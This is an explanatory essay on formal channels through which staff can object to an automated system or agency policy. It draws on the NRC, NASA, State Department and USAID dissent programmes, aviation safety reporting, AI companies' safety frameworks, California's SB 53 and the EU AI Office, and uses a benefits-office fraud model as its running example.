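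The strongest objection to a complete separation is that claimants would go on suffering from a caseworker's bad decisions without managers knowing. An office can address this by training a caseworker who does badly in two samples, then requiring approval for their overrides if a third sample is no better. A reviewer who finds an invented phone call or an altered income figure refers it for investigation straight away, because staff have no right to falsify the record.

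Reviewers should also report what they learn about the model. If second readers agree with 90 percent of overrides in shared-housing cases and 65 percent in other cases, the engineers should check how the model scores shared-housing claims. The caseworkers handling those claims probably don't need retraining.

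## Where can staff take an objection to the system itself?

A caseworker who thinks the fraud model is wrong about everyone in shared housing has to persuade someone with the authority to change it. Some US government agencies have had formal channels for this kind of objection since the 1970s, though mostly for disputes about nuclear safety, spaceflight and foreign policy. These objections have sometimes changed an agency's rules. But staff seldom use the channels, many fear that using them would harm their careers, and the State Department has had at least two confirmed cases of retaliation.

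### What overrides can't fix

Suppose again that the benefits office flags 500 shared-housing claims a month and that 200 of those claimants are honest. If the office has 200 caseworkers, each handles two or three of these flags a month, and on average one concerns an honest claimant. A caseworker who makes no mistakes will clear about one honest person a month, while the other 199 go to colleagues who may trust the score. Her managers will see only a slightly higher override rate, which could just mean that she is lenient.

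A formal channel should give an employee who objects to the system a written answer. A manager who has to write down reasons must address the employee's figures, and she can then point out any mistake. Someone outside her chain of command should decide, since her own managers may have bought the system and may also set her pay. She also needs protection from retaliation and a deadline for the answer, so that the office can't ignore her indefinitely.

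The office also needs a rule for what happens to the claims during the review. The model gives them a 0.80 probability of fraud, and the caseworker thinks the true figure is 0.60. With the office's harms of 3 for a wrongful suspension and 1 for a wrongful payment, the monthly totals for all 500 claims are:

| | The model is right | The caseworker is right |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend all 500 | 300 | 600 |
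| Pay all 500 | 400 | 300 |

If *q* is the probability that she is right, the expected harm is 300 + 300*q* from suspending the claims and 400 − 100*q* from paying them. Paying does less expected harm once *q* is above 0.25, so the office should stop suspending these claims if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that she is right, even if it is not yet convinced. If it keeps suspending them and she is right, each month of review adds 300 units of avoidable harm.

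*Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of six agencies' dissent channels by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes the process NASA created after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. The two sides of a disagreement write a joint document with the facts they agree on and their opposing positions, and a manager decides. NASA usually puts the contested decision on hold in the meantime. Managers can go ahead anyway if they accept responsibility for the risk, which stops a trivial complaint from halting a whole programme.

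POGO distinguishes channels that only make sure leaders hear an objection, such as the State Department's, from channels that must reach a decision on it, such as those at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

| Channel | Who decides | Time allowed | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, differing professional opinions (2023 rules) | An office director or regional administrator, after a panel reports | 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal | Senior officials can act at once if there is an immediate danger |
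| NASA, dissenting opinions | The relevant manager, with appeals up to the head of NASA | No fixed limit | The decision is usually on hold |
| State Department, Dissent Channel | Nobody has to settle the dispute, but policy planners reply | Usually about 60 days | Staff must still obey lawful orders |

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC, which regulates the American nuclear industry, set up its Differing Professional Opinions programme in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Staff can use the programme to challenge a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. Since 2006, they have also been able to object to a draft through a separate "non-concurrence" process.

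Under a directive from the NRC (2023), an engineer who disagrees with the agency's position should normally talk to her managers first. If that fails, she files a form that explains the position, her objection, what could happen if the agency rejects it, and what the agency could do instead. A programme manager screens the form and may arrange a meeting to settle the dispute informally. If the dispute isn't settled that way, a panel of NRC experts who are independent of the disputed issue reviews it and writes a report. An office director or regional administrator then decides and gives the engineer the reasons. She can appeal to the executive director for operations, a senior career official.

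The 2023 target times for a decision and an appeal added up to about ten months. An engineer who wanted confidentiality could ask a manager to file for her, but the programme didn't accept fully anonymous objections. The programme protected her objection, but if she lost, she had to carry out any tasks that followed from the decision, even if she still disagreed.

The panel is more independent than the person who receives its report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a 2017 case in which staff challenged the NRC's approval of a plant owner's requests. The staff could nominate one member of a panel of at least three, so the other members could always outvote their nominee. The director of the NRC's reactor office made the final decision, and a director has an obvious reason to reject a report that criticises his own office. The Department of Energy's version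 of the process partly remedies this by requiring a senior official's approval before a decision-maker can depart from the panel's recommendations.

In 2019, an NRC employee's objection about reactor fuel led the agency to clarify its policies and processes, after he appealed against an initial rejection. The executive director commended him for his critical thinking. POGO found that such changes and commendations were not uncommon.

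Each year from 2010 to 2018, staff filed on average a little over three differing professional opinions and almost 15 non-concurrences. The non-concurrence process is simpler, and managers may find it easier to change a draft than to reverse a decision. It's hard to tell from these counts how well either process works. In the NRC's own review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) found that interviewees widely agreed that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. A year with few filings could mean that staff had settled their disputes by talking, or that they were afraid to file.

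### How much do NRC staff fear retaliation?

Every respondent to a 2016 survey of people who had filed a differing professional opinion reported negative consequences, such as changed responsibilities or exclusion from meetings. But Lochbaum (2018) points out in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that a 100 percent result could have come from a single person. He estimated from the percentages in the 2013 survey that nine people had answered it.

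The survey's favourable result also rests on a small sample. According to POGO, 89 percent of respondents in 2013 thought their panel had done a timely review, which would be eight people out of nine. Yet most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120.

Surveys of the whole agency are better evidence, since nearly 80 percent of staff typically answered them. In 2015, 68 percent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Twenty percent said they had heard of someone in the past year who experienced a negative reaction for raising a differing view. Hundreds of people can hear about the same case, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of objectors suffered. But even an exaggerated story harms the agency if it puts staff off objecting.

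The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that only 15 percent of NRC staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through the programme. Fear probably explains only part of this. In another survey, described in the group's *Chillin' at the NRC*, nearly a fifth of staff thought using the programme would harm a person's career. Many of the others may prefer to talk to a supervisor, as the NRC tells them to do first.

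Some managers made the fear worse. Troy Pruett, who was in charge of reactor projects in one of the NRC's regions, filed an objection himself and complained in 2017 about senior executives' remarks about the programme. One remark he quoted was that differing professional opinions "are nuclear bombs".

Staff also had reason to doubt that the NRC's inspector general, who takes complaints from employees who suffer retaliation, would protect them. In 2012, the inspector general referred an engineer, Lawrence Criscione, for criminal prosecution after he sent congressional offices an unclassified report about the danger to a reactor if a dam upstream failed. The prosecutor declined to bring a case, and Criscione kept his job. He had gone to Congress instead of using the internal programme, but his case might still have made colleagues wary of using it.

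### The NRC's faster process

In March 2026, the NRC cut its target for handling a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that a new screening tool ranks each objection by its importance to safety, and the agency spends more effort on the highly ranked ones. The agency also checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue. Staff who review an objection now work on it full time until they finish, instead of fitting it around their normal jobs.

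Congress had told the agency to keep any delay caused by an objection in proportion to the safety issue. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, had also recommended faster decisions and "off-ramps" from the process. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said the agency didn't want to spend years on an issue that wasn't very important.

In two trials of the new process, the NRC took an average of 7.5 business days to answer objections to drafts, down from 59 days. Neither trial involved a settled position, so they don't show that the agency can review one in three or four weeks. They also don't show that the answers were right. In a 2018 survey, most people who had used either process cared more about whether it was effective than whether it was fast.

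The screening tool could also create a problem, because the objector and the agency may disagree about how important the issue is. Suppose the benefits office's engineers rate the shared-housing complaint as minor because the model is accurate overall. The caseworker will then get a quick answer based on the assumption she was challenging. A screener who didn't build the model would be less likely to make this mistake, particularly if the caseworker could appeal against the rating.

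### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War, when its leaders found that they weren't getting accurate information from the field. Employees of the department and of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) could send a message to the policy planning staff in the Secretary of State's office. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), the chairperson of the department's Open Forum, a staff group, objected to the proposed procedures because they didn't require the department to act on a dissent.

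The channel's main weakness is still its replies, which several former employees told POGO might simply repeat existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who challenged the US embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion, couldn't remember getting a formal reply. Long afterwards, he heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop a policy already under way.

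Use of the U.S. State Department's Dissent Channel peaked in 1977, under President Carter. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) counts 33 messages that year, while the Alicia Patterson Foundation's 1984 report, *dissent in the foreign service*, counts 28. That report says staff sent only five in 1983, under President Reagan, and that many officers openly admitted they were afraid to use the channel. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) counts just two messages in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* gives a total of more than 200 between 1971 and 1995, or about eight a year.

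The Foreign Service Journal (2005) blamed the decline on a reluctance to contradict the administration. That is plausible, but one person wrote some of the many messages sent in the late 1970s, so the peak may exaggerate how willing staff were to object. The counts also don't reflect how many people signed each message. More than 1,000 employees signed a 2017 memo against President Trump's ban on travel from several Muslim-majority countries, and it would have counted as one message.

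The memo leaked, and the White House press secretary said that the dissenters "should either get with the program or they can go". In Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023), an official with a 38-year career recalled some hostility under Trump, and a colleague praised the open discussion of Israel and Gaza under Biden. The department prohibited retaliation under both presidents, so staff were evidently responding to their leaders' behaviour as well as the written rule.

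The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) threatened to discipline anyone who retaliated against a dissenter or revealed a dissenter's message to unauthorised people. In practice, those who retaliated kept their jobs. In 1978, an employment board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia whose messages had criticised the Australian government. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file, but he had already been pushed into retirement, and the ambassador stayed in office for another three years. In the 1990s, the department's inspector general confirmed that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had retaliated against two subordinates who opposed her decision to grant a visa to the president of Sinn Féin. The Secretary of State reprimanded her, but she remained ambassador.

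The inspector general didn't substantiate two later complaints, from 2014 and 2015. That isn't strong evidence that retaliation had stopped, because the department's career system makes it easy to hide. Diplomats who miss promotion for too long must leave, and promotion depends on getting good assignments. A manager can end someone's career by recommending a rival for a post, without mentioning the dissent. The benefits office would have the same difficulty detecting retaliation if a caseworker who criticised the model kept missing out on promotion.

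### When a dissent changed a screening rule

The closest parallel to the shared-housing complaint comes from USAID, which opened its own Direct Channel in 2011. The agency promised to acknowledge a message within four business days and give a substantive answer within 30. José Garzón, a foreign service officer, used the channel in 2013 to complain that USAID had employed too few Hispanic people.

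Donald Steinberg, USAID's deputy administrator at the time, told POGO that the agency had been rejecting applicants without a master's degree to cut a huge number of applications to a manageable size. He said it then found that this removed a disproportionately high share of minority applicants, and changed its hiring standards. A recruiter who made exceptions for a few good candidates might never have discovered the pattern, because it was visible only across all the applications.

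Garzón nonetheless said that his dissent had "bounced like a dead cat". He may have thought the change was too small, or perhaps nobody told him that his message had caused it. An organisation that changes a system after an objection should tell the objector exactly what it changed, partly because colleagues will ask whether complaining was worth it.

Almost no one used the channel. Steinberg could remember only one message, and another senior official recalled a handful a year. Both regretted not doing more to publicise it. But Steinberg saw more reports come directly to his office after the agency announced the channel, so it may have encouraged people to speak up even if they didn't use the email address.

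Supporters of the Dissent Channel make a similar argument about indirect effects. The Foreign Service Journal says messages have led to policy reviews, altered timetables and influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the article presents the department's own view and recent messages are classified. Some dissents clearly failed. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports an award to ten officers who had used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, which went ahead anyway.

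### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has a channel that people use far more often. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent the Aviation Safety Reporting System more than two million reports of safety problems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so a pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude has good reason not to tell the agency. NASA can't punish pilots, and it removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to its database.

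Reporting also benefits the pilot. If he broke a rule unintentionally and sent NASA a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine him or suspend his licence, even if it learns of the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A diplomat who uses the Dissent Channel gets nothing comparable, which may help explain the difference in numbers. The pilot is also usually reporting an event, whereas the diplomat is telling senior officials that their policy is wrong.

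The reports show that a hazard exists but not how common it is, because reporting is voluntary. The system also doesn't settle arguments. A pilot who thinks an airport's approach procedure is dangerous can alert others but has no right to a ruling.

In 1987, after the Challenger disaster, NASA set up a similar system for its own staff and contractors. They post their reports to an outside contractor, who removes anything that would identify the sender. Investigators may not try to find out who sent a report, and any who find out by accident must leave the case. By 2020, people had used the system at least 808 times, or almost 25 times a year. POGO notes that NASA closes a case only after finishing all corrective action, which usually takes nine to 18 months for problems that aren't critical.

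The benefits office could use a system like this to learn about merged records, missing payslips and other faults that staff might not report under their own names. If 15 caseworkers independently reported that the model was counting housemates' wages as a claimant's income, the engineers would know where to look. But a confidential report wouldn't be enough for the shared-housing complaint. The caseworker would need to show her figures and answer questions about them, which is difficult if nobody knows who she is. The NRC's surrogate arrangement, in which a manager passes messages between her and the panel, would suit her better.

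### Companies that build AI

Companies that build AI now use it to assess their own work. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how far AI had automated its research, based on ratings by its own models. A researcher who thinks the model misjudged one project is in the same position as a caseworker who thinks one flag is wrong. If she thinks the ratings overstate AI's contribution across the company, she needs to take her objection to someone who can change the method.

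The companies' published safety policies mainly cover cases where someone has broken the rules, rather than objections to the system itself. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for its most capable models, promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches to the officer in charge of the policy. Reports about that officer could go to the board. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is somewhat broader because it lets employees raise concerns about how the company carries out the framework, as well as about violations. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names internal councils that review the company's response when a model reaches a warning level.

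A company can follow every step of its procedure and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose an AI model grades safety tests too generously, and managers approve a release based on its grades. If the policy allowed them to use the model, nobody has broken a rule. An engineer who has found the grading errors needs a right to a technical review, like the one NRC staff have, and a rule on whether the release can go ahead during the review.

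To judge any of these arrangements, outsiders would have to look beyond the policies and find out how many people had raised concerns, how long the answers took and what happened to the people who complained. The NRC has published figures on all three, and some of them reflect badly on it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies developing the most powerful AI models. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. They need reasonable cause for what they believe, much like whistleblowers elsewhere. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause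 more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also have an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and tell their officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. This is more than the State Department promises its diplomats. But the law doesn't set a deadline for resolving a report or require the company to delay a release while it investigates, and the company could truthfully tell the person every month that the investigation was continuing.

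The law would probably not protect the researcher who thinks the automation ratings are too high, unless the error hid a catastrophic danger or made a public statement about such a danger misleading. An engineer outside the safety teams would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

In November 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models, opened a channel where people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports about the Act. Staff can therefore take an objection outside the company, but only if they suspect a breach of the law. The companies' own policies have the same gap.

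Third-party evaluators embedded in the company could help to fill that gap. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator who already knew the systems could check the engineer's claim about the safety tests by regrading a sample of them without seeing the model's grades.

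For this to work, the engineer would need permission to approach the evaluator without asking her manager, and the evaluator would need access to the original test results. The company also shouldn't be able to end the arrangement because it disliked a finding. If the evaluator's report goes only to the managers who approved the release, they can set it aside, as an NRC office director can set aside a panel's report.
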